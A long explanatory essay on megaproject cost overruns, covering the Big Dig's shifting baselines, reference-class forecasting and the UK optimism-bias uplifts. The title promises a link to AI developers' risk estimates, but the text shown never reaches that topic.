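# Independent cost estimates and optimism-bias uplifts in megaproject appraisal, and whether they could correct AI developers' risk estimates

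## Why sponsors' cost estimates need correcting

A megaproject is a project that costs a billion US dollars or more, such as a high-speed railway, a large dam or an Olympic Games. Before a government pays for one, its officials appraise it by comparing its expected costs and benefits, then advise on whether to go ahead. The cost estimate usually comes from the sponsor, the body that proposes the project and normally wants it approved. Researchers who compare these estimates with final costs find that sponsors underestimate far more often than they overestimate. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) calculated that low cost estimates and inflated benefits together lead planners to overstate the benefit-cost ratio by roughly 50 to 200 per cent, depending on the type of project.

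A sponsor begins with a base estimate, which is the cost of doing the work as planned with nothing added for risk. On top of it comes contingency, money held for risks that materialise. Ministers or a board approve the project on the strength of those figures, contractors build it, and the accounts at the end give the outturn cost. Cost overrun is the gap between an earlier estimate and the outturn cost, as a percentage of that estimate:

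overrun = (outturn cost − estimate) ÷ estimate × 100

A bridge with an estimate of £200 million and an outturn cost of £260 million has an overrun of 30 per cent. Choosing which figures to compare is harder than calculating the overrun, because a large project goes through several estimates and inflation reduces the value of money during the project.

### One project, five overruns

The Central Artery/Tunnel project in Boston, known as the Big Dig, put an elevated highway underground. The Federal Highway Administration approved its environmental impact statement in 1985, with a cost estimate of $2.6 billion. Planners had produced that figure before any detailed technical studies. It was in 1982 dollars, as federal rules required, and left out the cost of shielding the neighbourhoods along the route. The National Academies' *Completing the "Big Dig"* (2003) used a projected total of $14.6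 billion. According to Roads & Bridges' *Big believer* (2007), spending had passed that figure by the time all sections were open, and the final bill was heading for about $15 billion.

Taking $14.6 billion as the outturn cost, the overrun was 212 per cent after adjusting for inflation. The project's managers used an index of construction prices to convert each year's actual or projected spending into 1982 dollars, then added up the differences. They attributed about $6.5 billion of the growth to inflation, which leaves an outturn cost of about $8.1 billion in 1982 dollars. Without this adjustment, the overrun is $12.0 billion, or 462 per cent, but that figure unfairly compares an estimate in 1982 dollars with spending in the dollars of each year of the work.

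Even the corrected figure depends on how the analyst treats delay and which price index they use. The schedule had slipped by six years while prices kept rising, so delay caused some of the cost increase that the managers attributed to inflation. Where construction prices rise faster than general prices, an analyst who uses a construction index removes more of the cost growth, and reports a smaller overrun, than one who uses an index for the whole economy.

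In 1994 officials told the public that the project would cost $8 billion. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *A History of Central Artery/Tunnel Project Finances 1994–2001* (2001) found that the state's management consultant had forecast $13.8 billion that November, and that managers had reduced the number through a long list of exclusions, deductions and accounting assumptions. From 1997 managers held the official figure at $10.8 billion, partly by counting a credit of almost $900 million for insurance.

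| Estimate used as baseline | Estimate | Outturn cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 statement, ignoring inflation | $2.6bn | $14.6bn | 462% |
| 1985 statement, both figures in 1982 dollars | $2.6bn | $8.1bn | 212% |
| Public figure, 1994 | $8.0bn | $14.6bn | 83% |
| Official figure from 1997 | $10.8bn | $14.6bn | 35% |
| Consultant's forecast, November 1994 | $13.8bn | $14.6bn | 6% |

The last three rows take the published dollars at face value. None of the five percentages is a mistake in arithmetic, and a newspaper could print any of them. (Interest is a further complication. Analysts normally leave it out of both figures; the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General expected it to push the total above $18 billion.)

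The right baseline for measuring cost overrun depends on the question. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, measure from the budget at the formal decision to build, because they want to know whether the people approving projects have good information at that point. Two of their critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, prefer the budget at the signing of contracts, which comes later and on average gives a lower overrun. That baseline is suitable for judging the contractors but not the approval, which has already happened by then. Flyvbjerg's group concede that their own baseline is often late too, because many projects pass the point of no return years before the formal decision.

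British figures suggest that overruns are larger when measured from earlier estimates. For the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), the consultancy Oxford Global Projects measured overruns from each of the three business cases that a British transport scheme goes through. For rail, the mean overrun was 56 per cent from the strategic outline case, 33 per cent from the outline case and 30 per cent from the full case, the last before approval. The early figures deserve some caution. The 80th-percentile overrun is exactly 61 percentage points higher from the strategic outline case than from the full case for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, IT and rolling stock alike. Six kinds of project are unlikely to show the same difference, so the consultants probably added one common allowance for early stages instead of measuring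 each kind separately.

### Reading a cost curve

A single estimate hides a range of possible costs. Analysts draw the range as a cumulative cost curve, with cost along the bottom and, up the side, the chance that the project will come in at or below that cost. The UK government data on 355 railways are enough to sketch one. For a railway with a base estimate of £100 million at the full business case, three points on the curve are:

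| Cost | Chance of not exceeding it |
|---|---|
| £100m (the base estimate) | about 30% |
| £119m | 50% |
| £160m | 80% |

The P50 is the cost that the project has a 50 per cent chance of not exceeding, here £119 million. The P80 is £160 million. A sponsor who budgets the base estimate has about a 30 per cent chance of staying within it. Raising that chance to 50 per cent adds £19 million to the budget, and raising it from 50 to 80 per cent adds another £41 million, which is more per percentage point.

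Estimators can also draw the curve for one project without looking at any others. Flyvbjerg explained the usual way of doing so in the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Public Hearing Transcript for Witness Bent Flyvbjerg 22 March 2018* (2018). A panel of experts fills in questionnaires about the risks they think likely, and a computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random outcomes from those judgements many times and counts how often each total cost comes up. If the panel is too optimistic, the P50 and P80 will be too low, even though the curve looks as precise as one drawn from finished railways.

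For construction costs, the mean is nearly always higher than the P50. Suppose a ministry approves ten projects at £100 million each. Nine finish at £110 million and one at £400 million, so the P50 is £110 million and the mean is £139 million. If the worst project had cost £700 million, the P50 would have stayed the same, but the mean would have been £169 million. Costs behave like this because there is a limit to how cheaply anyone can build a tunnel, but no limit to how far it can run over budget. A ministry that gives each of its ten projects a P50 budget sets aside £1.1 billion and receives bills for £1.39 billion, so whoever pays for many projects has to consider the mean. For the 355 railways, the mean is £130 million and the P50 is £119 million, even after the consultants dropped the top and bottom 5 per cent of cases to stop a few disasters from dominating the average.

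IT projects are the extreme case. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found a mean cost overrun of 27 per cent in 1,471 projects, but a sixth of the projects overran by an average of 200 per cent. Those alone contribute about 33 points to the mean, so the other five sixths must on average have come in slightly under budget. An IT manager could therefore work for a good part of a career without seeing a large overrun.

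The tail may even be too long for a mean to be much use. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, fitted a Pareto distribution to the overruns of 23 project types. In the tail of such a distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x falls in proportion to x^(−α). Doubling x cuts that chance to an eighth when α = 3, but only to a half when α = 1. When α is 1 or less the theoretical mean is infinite, and this was true only of IT among the 23 types. Any actual sample still has a finite average, but it tends to climb as the sample grows and includes worse failures, a problem the P50 and P80 do not have. The published average for IT rose from 27 per cent to 73 per cent when Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overrun*, enlarged the sample to 5,392 projects. That fits this pattern, though the two samples may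 well differ in other ways.

### The record by type of project

The table below gives overruns in constant prices, measured from the decision to build. The Olympic row comes from Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). Friedemann reproduces the book's figures in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

| Type | Projects | Mean overrun | Spread | Source |
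|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 977 | 22% | median 16%, P80 47% | UK government |
| Rail | 355 | 30% | median 19%, P80 60% | UK government |
| IT | 5,303 | 42% | median 0%, P80 50% | UK government |
| Dams | part of a pool of 2,062 | 85% | long upper tail across the pool (skewness 23.2) | Flyvbjerg and Bester |
| Olympic Games | part of a pool of over 16,000 | 157% | 76% of Games above 50%, averaging 200% | Friedemann |

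The means for roads, rail and IT leave out the extreme cases at both ends, but the other two means may not, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The Olympic mean must also be based on few cases, because there have been few Games.

The mean overruns for some project types have changed as the data grew. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) gave mean overruns of 44.7 per cent for rail (standard deviation 38.4), 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels (62.4) and 20.4 per cent for roads (29.9). The rail figure later fell to 40 per cent in the pool of 2,062 projects and to 30 per cent in the British update, while the road figure has hardly changed. One circle of researchers has therefore published mean rail overruns ranging from 30 to about 45 per cent.

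Flyvbjerg and his collaborators compiled nearly all of these numbers, and Oxford Global Projects built its database on his. Outsiders cannot easily recheck the figures, because the organisations that supply the data often insist on non-disclosure agreements. The researchers include every project for which they can get reliable figures, so the sample is not random. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this makes their results understate cost overruns, because well-run projects keep better records and embarrassed managers withhold theirs. That is plausible, but nobody can test it using the database alone.

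The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, examined 542 projects from a consultancy's database and found that only 34 per cent overran, with a mean overrun of 24 per cent. Flyvbjerg's group reject the study because the institute mostly measured from after the award of contracts, assumed no early overrun where it had no early data, and deleted 56 of the worst cases. All three choices lower the result, yet the mean was still well above zero. In 51 projects for which the institute collected the data itself, 65 per cent overran, by a mean of 52 per cent. Love, who has criticised the Oxford work, had his own sample of 58 Australian projects, of which 55 overran. The frequency and size of overruns are open to argument, but it is clear that estimates tend to be too low.

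### The inside view and the outside view

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that forecasters go wrong largely because they neglect "distributional information", the record of how similar ventures turned out. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) trace the inside view and the outside view, two approaches that researchers on overruns now take for granted, to that work. A planner taking the inside view builds a forecast from the parts of the plan, such as the months needed for design and for digging, while one taking the outside view starts from how comparable projects turned out.

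Kahneman's own example, which Flyvbjerg retells, concerned a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the job would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same point. He said after some thought that about 40 per cent had given up, and that he could recall none that finished in under seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. He had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate. The team carried on regardless and finished after eight years.

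Researchers have proposed four causes for the pattern in the cost data, and they disagree about how much each contributes. Optimism leads planners to judge the future more favourably than experience warrants, without intending to mislead. In strategic misrepresentation, sponsors deliberately understate the cost because a true figure might lose them approval. Selection would produce overruns even if every estimator were honest and right on average, because governments tend to approve projects that look cheap, and those include more than their share of underestimates. Plain error covers what planners failed to foresee in a complex job, such as bad ground or a change in what the client wanted.

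### Two families of correction

A government that distrusts a sponsor's figure can get an independent cost estimate, in which people outside the sponsor's chain of command work out the full cost again from the project's design and plans. This removes the motive to make the project look good. The new team may still be too optimistic, because it is also reasoning from the details of one plan, and Kahneman and Tversky found that experts share many of the lay public's errors of judgement. An independent estimate also requires skilled people and access to the sponsor's information.

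The alternative is an uplift, a percentage that officials add to the sponsor's estimate because past estimates of the same kind fell short by about that much. An uplift costs little to apply, and because it takes the outside view, officials don't need to know why past estimates fell short. But a careful sponsor gets the same percentage as a careless one. An uplift can also be too small. For bridges and tunnels at the earliest stage, the UK government figure at the 80th percentile is 123 per cent. Adding that to the Big Dig's first estimate, from 1985, would have given $5.8 billion in 1982 dollars, still $2.3 billion less than the actual cost.

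## Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting is the usual way of calculating an uplift from data. A forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind (the reference class), works out how far their estimates fell short, and assumes the new estimate will be wrong in a similar way. According to Flyvbjerg, the first project to use the method was Edinburgh's Tram Line 2, and the UK Department for Transport has since made it a routine part of appraisal.

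### From ten tram lines to one estimate

Suppose a city wants a new tram line and the sponsor's base estimate is £200 million. The forecaster first chooses a reference class, which in this example is ten invented tram lines with reliable accounts. For each line, she calculates the overrun by comparing the estimate at the decision to build with the final cost, both in the same year's prices. She then sorts the lines from smallest overrun to largest and notes, for each one, the share of the class whose overrun was no larger.

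| Line | Estimate | Outturn cost | Overrun | Share of class at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £250m | £230m | −8% | 10% |
| B | £150m | £153m | 2% | 20% |
| C | £400m | £420m | 5% | 30% |
| D | £100m | £111m | 11% | 40% |
| E | £300m | £348m | 16% | 50% |
| F | £125m | £155m | 24% | 60% |
| G | £200m | £262m | 31% | 70% |
| H | £180m | £261m | 45% | 80% |
| I | £500m | £850m | 70% | 90% |
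| J | £220m | £528m | 140% | 100% |

The last two columns together are the cumulative distribution. Whoever is paying for the new line must now decide how large a chance of overrun to accept. For a 50 per cent chance, the forecaster reads off the overrun at P50, and for a 20 per cent chance the overrun at P80. That overrun is the uplift, and she applies it like this:

corrected estimate = base estimate × (1 + overrun at percentile p)

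The overrun at percentile p is the smallest overrun in the class that at least p per cent of the projects did not exceed. At P50 that is line E's 16 per cent, so the corrected estimate is £200 million × 1.16 = £232 million. At P80 it is line H's 45 per cent, which gives £290 million. Some software instead interpolates between neighbouring projects, which would put the P50 uplift halfway between lines E and F, at 20 per cent, and the corrected estimate at £240 million.

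Ten projects are enough to show the arithmetic but too few for a reliable P80. If nobody had kept the accounts for line H, the P50 uplift would still be 16 per cent, but the P80 uplift would rise to line I's 70 per cent and the corrected estimate would rise to £340 million.

The calculation treats the new line as an average member of its class, but a sponsor will often argue that the line is better than average. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, says the last step of the method is to place the project at an appropriate point in the distribution. He warns that this step takes some intuition and can therefore reintroduce optimism bias.

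The forecaster also has to know how much contingency the old estimates included. Flyvbjerg, who wrote that guidance for the department with the consultancy COWI, could not find this out for the original budgets, and he told planners to add the uplift to a standard budget, including its standard contingency. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects, which revised the figures for the UK government in 2020, removed contingency from the old estimates and told planners to apply the uplift to the base estimate alone. A planner who applied the newer percentages to a budget that included contingency would count some of the risk twice.

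### The 2004 uplifts for UK transport

Flyvbjerg had cost data on 353 projects. He rejected 85 because the data were poor, and used the 252 remaining projects that were in Europe and North America. These were 172 roads, 46 railways, and 34 bridges and tunnels, which the department calls fixed links. Most of the roads were British, but only three of the railways and four of the fixed links were. He measured overruns against the estimate at the decision to build, in constant prices.

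| Mode | P50 | P60 | P70 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 24% | 27% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 40% | 45% | 51% | 57% | 68% |
| Fixed links | 23% | 26% | 34% | 55% | 83% |

The rail uplifts start high and rise slowly because many railway estimates were too low by fairly similar amounts. The uplifts for fixed links start lower but rise to 83 per cent at P90 because a few bridges and tunnels had very large cost overruns. Only three or four of the 34 fixed links lie above P90, so the 83 per cent figure could easily have been different. Flyvbjerg had no data of his own for buildings and IT, so he used the Treasury's generic percentages.

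In one worked example, Flyvbjerg mistakenly gives a P80 budget of £504 million for a metro with an initial budget of £300 million. The P80 uplift of 57 per cent would make the budget £471 million, and £504 million is the P90 figure.

He advised funders with many projects to use P50, because savings on one project can offset overruns on another. For a stand-alone project with no other source of money, he recommended P80 to P90. He treats P50 as the average, but the mean overrun is usually higher, so a funder who budgets at P50 across a portfolio will probably still run short.

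### What changed in 2020

Oxford Global Projects had much larger reference classes. The table compares the two sets of uplifts for a project at the decision to build.

| Mode | Projects, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | P50, 2004 | P50, 2020 | P80, 2004 | P80, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Fixed links | 34 | 117 | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

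The P50 uplift for rail fell by half. To have an even chance of staying within budget, a £300 million metro needed £420 million under the 2004 figures and needs £357 million under the newer ones. Its P80 budget rises slightly, from £471 million to £480 million. The lower P50 uplift is weak evidence that railway estimators have improved, because the reference class also changed. The newer class is nearly eight times as large and includes 69 railways in Asia, while the 2004 class included none. Removing contingency from the old estimates should, if anything, have made the overruns bigger. For roads, the typical error did not change, but the P80 uplift rose by 15 percentage points.

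The consultants also calculated uplifts for the two earlier business cases and were surprised to find that, for almost every kind of project, the P50 uplift is the same at all three stages. For rail it stays at 19 per cent, while the P80 uplift falls from 121 per cent at the strategic outline case to 77 per cent at the outline case and 60 per cent at the full case. They suggest that construction risks remain until construction starts, that planners cling to their first figure, and that costs change greatly only in the minority of projects whose scope changes greatly.

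These explanations are reasonable, but they may account only for the common allowance that the consultants seem to have added for early stages. Between the outline and full business cases, too, the P80 uplift falls by exactly 17 percentage points for five of the seven kinds of project. The Department for Transport's *Transport appraisal review* recommended a more rigorous investigation of project costs and of the trade-offs in early design.

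Forecasters can correct other quantities in the same way. Across 132 railways, passenger numbers were on average 25 per cent below forecast, and across the road projects traffic was 5 per cent below. If a railway has a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 2.0, adding 30 per cent to its costs reduces the ratio to 1.54, and also cutting its benefits by 25 per cent reduces it to about 1.15. The department requires the correction for capital costs but asks only for sensitivity tests on benefits, so the ratio ministers see may still be too high.

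### The values the department uses

The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) lists one uplift for each kind of project at each stage, and appraisers no longer choose a percentile.

| Category | Strategic outline case | Outline case | Full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Fixed links | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
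| IT | 69% | 50% | 42% |
| Land and property | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| Rolling stock | 61% | 38% | 35% |

The Department for Transport's web page for *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* now lists the May 2024 version as the previous one. A newer edition is in force, so anyone appraising a scheme should check these values against it.

The percentages are the mean overruns from the 2020 update, excluding extreme cases. The department used the mean of the British projects for roads and the mean of the international class for everything else. The mean for land at the full business case was −4 per cent, which the department rounded up to zero. A mean suits a department with many schemes, but it gives less protection to any single scheme. The rail uplift of 30 per cent lies between P50 and P80, so a rail project budgeted with that uplift would still have roughly a 40 per cent chance of overrunning.

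When a scheme combines several kinds of work, appraisers apply a separate uplift to each part. For a £200 million metro at the full business case stage, with £170 million of railway and £30 million of software, the railway estimate rises to £221 million and the software estimate to £42.6 million, for a total of £263.6 million.

The department requires these uplifts only in the economic case, the part of the appraisal that compares costs with benefits. For the budget, it tells sponsors to set their contingency using a quantified risk assessment, which is an inside view based on the particular scheme's risks. So officials can use the outside view to decide whether a scheme is worth building, then fund it on the sponsor's own view of its risks.

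### Choosing the class

A narrow class resembles the new project more closely than a broad one, but it has fewer members, so its upper percentiles depend on a few cases. Cantarelli and colleagues review a study of 52 projects in which Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate, but that each additional property made the classes smaller and the results less reliable.

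The choice of reference class can matter as much as the choice of percentile. Under the 2004 guidance, a guided busway counted as a road if its buses ran on rubber wheels and as a railway if they ran on tracks. A busway estimated at £100 million would have needed a P80 budget of £132 million as a road and £157 million as a railway, so a sponsor who could choose the class would have had good reason to classify it as a road.

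Oxford Global Projects tried to remove judgement from the choice of reference class by starting with a broad class and splitting it only where a statistical test found a difference. The consultants mainly used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the overruns of two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Bridges and tunnels did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), so the consultants kept them together. They also found no significant link between overrun and budget size (p = 0.50). Projects with longer planned durations had larger overruns (13 per cent for three-year projects and 30 per cent for ten-year ones), but the trend was no longer significant once the consultants accounted for project type.

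This procedure is weak when one of the groups is small. The six British bridges and tunnels in the data overran by 60 per cent on average, against 28 per cent for the full class of 117. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the consultants recommended the international class. But with only six projects, the test could have missed a large, real difference. The consultants' decision is defensible, since six cases may well be unrepresentative, but a shortage of British data is a poor reason to believe that British bridges and tunnels are like those elsewhere. The consultants regard 20 projects as the minimum for a class, twice the number Flyvbjerg suggested in 2004.

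There were enough British road projects to form a separate reference class. They did not differ significantly from roads abroad on the Wilcoxon test (p = 0.08), but they did on three other tests, and the consultants recommended using the British figures for costs. Using them lowers the P80 uplift at the full business case from 47 to 37 per cent.

More data does not help if the projects are too different. Network Rail supplied records of 5,294 completed projects, which far outnumbered the 355 railways in the reference class. Most were maintenance and enhancement jobs, with a median size of £650,000, and the consultants left them out of the figures for new railways.

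Some projects have no obvious reference class. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan suggest using projects of similar novelty and complexity. That is better than having no outside view, but the forecaster has to judge which projects are similar, and different people may well give different answers. Cantarelli and colleagues call for experiments on how much managers' choices vary when they draw a class from the same data.

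### Weights and priors

Researchers have looked for ways to keep a large reference class while giving more weight to its most relevant cases. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed similarity-based forecasting, in which experts judge how closely each past case resembles the new project, and the closest cases get more weight. Zani, Adey and Carroll draw their weights from empirical distributions instead of expert judgement.

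If the projects are weighted, the forecaster reads down the sorted list until she reaches p per cent of the total weight, instead of p per cent of the projects. Suppose an expert decides that lines G, H and I in the invented class are most like the new tram and should each count double, which brings the total weight to 13. The running total reaches half of that at line G and 80 per cent at line I, so the P50 uplift rises from 16 to 31 per cent and the P80 uplift from 45 to 70 per cent. An expert who doubled lines A, B and C instead would lower the P50 uplift to 11 per cent and leave the P80 uplift at 45 per cent. Weighting lets experts use more of what they know about the project, but it also gives them another way to get the answer they want.

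A Bayesian forecaster treats the class as a prior, meaning a belief held before looking at the details of the new project, and then updates it with the project's own risk analysis. In the simplest version both are normal distributions. If the class has mean overrun m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and the project's analysis predicts m₂ with standard deviation s₂, then

combined overrun = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) ÷ (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

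Each source counts in proportion to its precision. Suppose the class suggests an overrun of 30 per cent, give or take 30 points, while the project team predicts 10 per cent, give or take 15. The team's figure gets four times the weight, and the combined overrun is 14 per cent. If the team's past predictions were in fact off by 30 points, the two sources should count equally and the answer is 20 per cent. Teams that are too optimistic about cost are often too sure of themselves as well, so the forecaster should take s₂ from the team's record, not from what it claims. (Normal distributions also fit overruns badly because of the long upper tail, and serious applications use other shapes.)

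The evidence for these hybrids is encouraging but thin. Bordley found that a Bayesian combination had a smaller error than either the class or the project model alone. The consultants describe his data as eight car-manufacturing plans, but Cantarelli and colleagues describe them as simulated scenarios. Kim and Reinschmidt updated the forecast with actual spending during the work, and on one bridge project this was more accurate than either view alone. At an Australian road authority, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic found that a mixture of reference-class forecasting and ordinary contingency beat ordinary contingency alone. The mixture did worse than risk-based estimating, which uses past performance to model each cost component separately, but their sample for that comparison was small.

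### How accurate are the forecasts?

Nearly all the tests are back-tests, in which researchers calculate what the method would have predicted for finished projects and compare that with the outturn cost. They often score a method by its mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the miss as a percentage of the actual cost, ignoring its direction. This is a sensible way to score a P50 forecast but a poor way to score a P80 forecast, which is meant to be too high for four projects out of five. A P80 is accurate if about 80 per cent of later projects stay within it.

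Bayram and Al-Jibouri's study of 420 completed public buildings in Turkey has the strongest design. They used three quarters of the records to draw the curve and the other quarter, about 105 buildings, to test it. The corrected contract sums were closer to the final costs than the uncorrected ones, though the size of the gain varied with the measure of error. Because the test buildings played no part in setting the uplifts, the researchers could not have tuned the method to fit them. But all the buildings came from the same pool, so the result is little evidence of how well the uplifts would work in another country or after a change in the building industry.

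In a second paper the same researchers compared reference-class forecasting with regression, neural networks and other techniques. It did best with early estimates, which were made from floor area before the design existed. Once there was a design, linear regression and one type of neural network did better. In 2018 they looked at 369 buildings and found that detailed estimates from the finished design were no more accurate than the rough ones from floor area. Uplifts improved the early estimates considerably.

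In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference-class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, which projects the final cost from spending and progress so far. They built four reference classes, ranging from construction projects in general to similar work by the same company. Reference-class forecasting did best for both cost and time, but only when the class was similar enough to the project. The narrowest class gave the most accurate cost forecasts.

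The UK guidance describes the test as covering 56 construction projects, while Cantarelli and colleagues say that its data came from a single project. Both could be right if the researchers drew the reference classes from a database of 56 projects and forecast only one, but the result would then be much weaker than it sounds. The method also scored well for stability, but any forecast will be stable if nobody revises it during the work.

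Park came closer to testing the method in practice, using records of 107 road, rail and building projects. The British projects had used reference-class forecasting and the American ones Monte Carlo simulation, and the British estimates were more accurate. But the two countries also differ in contracts, planning law and much else, so Park could not separate the effect of the forecasting method from the effect of building in Britain.

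Iceland is the best-known case where reference-class forecasting offered little benefit. Fridgeirsson applied it to 110 transport projects and concluded that the Icelandic Road Administration had no urgent need to adopt it. The administration's existing method, which uses time-series data, already worked well enough. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that the original estimates were too accurate to leave much room for improvement. An organisation should therefore measure its past errors before adopting a correction, and it needs those measurements anyway to build a reference class.

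Other results depend on the setting. Walczak and Majchrzak studied 65 projects at a chemical company and found that the method worked only for large projects that fell into uniform groups. Lordan-Perret and colleagues compared reference-class forecasting with traditional estimates, using decommissioning costs from nine American nuclear plants. Reference-class forecasting sometimes did worse at moderate confidence levels but tended to do better at high ones, though nine plants provide very little evidence about the high percentiles.

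Some of the favourable evidence does not test accuracy. In the 2020 update, Oxford Global Projects cites two studies of British offshore wind farms as showing that the method "increases the probability of delivering a project on time and on budget". The first used nine wind farms and recommended adding 15 per cent to the budget of the London Array. The second used ten and recommended adding 35 to 40 per cent for a 70 per cent chance of staying within budget. Any increase in a budget makes it easier to stay within it, whether or not the forecast was accurate. Oxford Global Projects also supplies reference-class forecasts itself, and its review of the literature is more favourable than the academic one.

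Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles from 2001 to 2025, which they found by searching two databases and following up citations. They found "substantial evidence" that reference-class forecasting predicts project costs more accurately, but thought the question might not be settled. Results were most consistent for large construction and engineering projects at an early stage. The review gives no average gain in accuracy because the studies' methods and measures differed too much to combine easily. Accuracy is also only part of the case for an uplift. In a study of World Bank dams, Jenkins and colleagues found that applying the correction stopped some bad projects but also good ones.

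Very few of the tests are prospective, meaning that they record the corrected forecast before construction, leave it unchanged, and compare it with the final cost years later. Cantarelli and colleagues summarise 29 studies and describe only one, by Themsen, as following a project over time. He studied a Danish public project costing billions of kroner and found that reference-class forecasting did not improve the estimate. One project is too few to settle whether the method works. Back-tests cannot settle it either, because they take everyone's behaviour as given and would miss the effect if managers spend more when they have a larger budget. Cantarelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to follow projects after the uplift and see where the extra money goes.

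## Where the Green Book percentages come from

Reference-class forecasting depends on records of past projects, and many public bodies have kept none. In Britain, they can instead take a percentage from a table by the Treasury (the finance ministry) that covers six broad types of project. The figures come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of 50 projects.

### Who has to follow the Green Book

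The table supplements the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on comparing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to meet a government objective. *The Green Book (2026)* requires government departments and their arm's length bodies to follow the guidance when they propose significant public spending. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, many English local authorities require it, and charities may have to use it when they bid for central government money. It binds the officials who write appraisals but not ministers, who can still approve a project that does badly in its appraisal.

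The Treasury used to allow for risk through the discount rate, the annual percentage by which appraisers reduce future costs and benefits to express them in today's terms. The old rate of 6 per cent included an allowance for risk, which treated every project alike and favoured those with late costs. A bill of £100 million due in ten years counts as £56 million at 6 per cent, but £71 million at the present rate of 3.5 per cent. The allowance therefore made future bills look smaller, even though they usually turn out larger than estimated. The Treasury wanted to replace it with an explicit percentage, and commissioned Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) to supply one.

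### The fifty projects

The Treasury gave Mott MacDonald a list of 60 projects, and the firm added 20 more. All had cost over £40 million in 2001 prices and dated from the previous 20 years. The Treasury listed at most ten projects per department, choosing the largest where a spending programme had more than ten, so the sample leans towards very big schemes. Mott MacDonald used only the 50 projects for which it found enough information. If bodies that keep poor records also control their costs poorly, as Flyvbjerg's group suspect of their own data, the averages are too low.

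The consultants first sorted the projects by sector, found that typical prisons and hospitals had similar overruns, and regrouped the projects into six types. The numbers below come from their project list.

| Type | What it covers | Conventional projects | Private finance projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | Buildings with no special design needs, such as offices, general hospitals, prisons and airport terminals | 14 | 3 |
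| Non-standard buildings | Specialist or innovative buildings, refurbishments, cramped or complicated sites | 7 | 0 |
| Standard civil engineering | Most new roads and some utility works | 3 | 4 |
| Non-standard civil engineering | Innovative rail, road and utility projects, upgrades and extensions | 13 | 0 |
| Equipment and development | Manufactured equipment, software and IT systems, leading-edge projects | 1 | 1 |
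| Outsourcing | IT services, facilities management, maintenance | 1 | 3 |

In a conventional project, the public body pays for the work as it is done and keeps most of the risk. Under the Private Finance Initiative, a company finances and builds the asset, often runs it for decades, and charges the public body a regular fee.

A building or civil engineering project counts as non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique, or unusually complex or difficult to build. The Jubilee Line Extension qualified because its builders had to tunnel close to the Palace of Westminster. Other cases are less clear. Mott MacDonald classed Great Ormond Street, a specialist children's hospital, as a standard building, although it gives specialist hospitals as an example of non-standard buildings. The consultants also chose these project types after a first look at the overruns, which makes it easier to end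 up with groups whose overruns differ.

### How the consultants measured the errors

For each project, the consultants calculated the cost and time overruns as percentages of the estimates. They called the result optimism bias, although it includes every cause of error, not only optimism. They converted costs to the prices of a common year. If a document gave no price year, they assumed its figures were in the prices of the year they were recorded. They removed contingency from the estimates where they could find it, but some business cases didn't make clear whether they included any.

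For conventional projects, the consultants measured overruns from the strategic outline case or the outline business case, whichever they could get. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which contains the official version of the table, describes the results as averages at the outline business case. Overruns are usually larger when measured from an earlier estimate, so including strategic outline cases probably makes the averages somewhat too high for the outline business case.

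Works duration covers design, mobilisation and construction. A project that starts and finishes two weeks late has a bias of zero on this measure, though its users still wait two weeks longer. Mott MacDonald also tried to measure the whole period from business case to completion, but gave no figures for it. Some projects had spent more than ten years in preparation, so even a serious delay was a small percentage of the whole period.

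The private finance projects had an average capital overrun of 1 per cent, against 47 per cent for conventional ones. Most of that gap is weak evidence of who builds more cheaply, because Mott MacDonald measured private finance projects from the full business case, when much more is known, and counted only the extra capital payments that the public body had to make. It did not count overspending that the company covered itself. The consultants therefore based the table on the conventional projects, but told appraisers to use it for both kinds.

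### How they attributed causes

Mott MacDonald also investigated why the estimates were wrong, using a form that listed 21 possible causes in five groups (procurement, the project itself, the client, the environment and outside influences), with space in each group for others. For each overrun, researchers and interviewees divided 100 points among the causes. The consultants then averaged the points for each type of project, leaving out projects that came in under their estimates.

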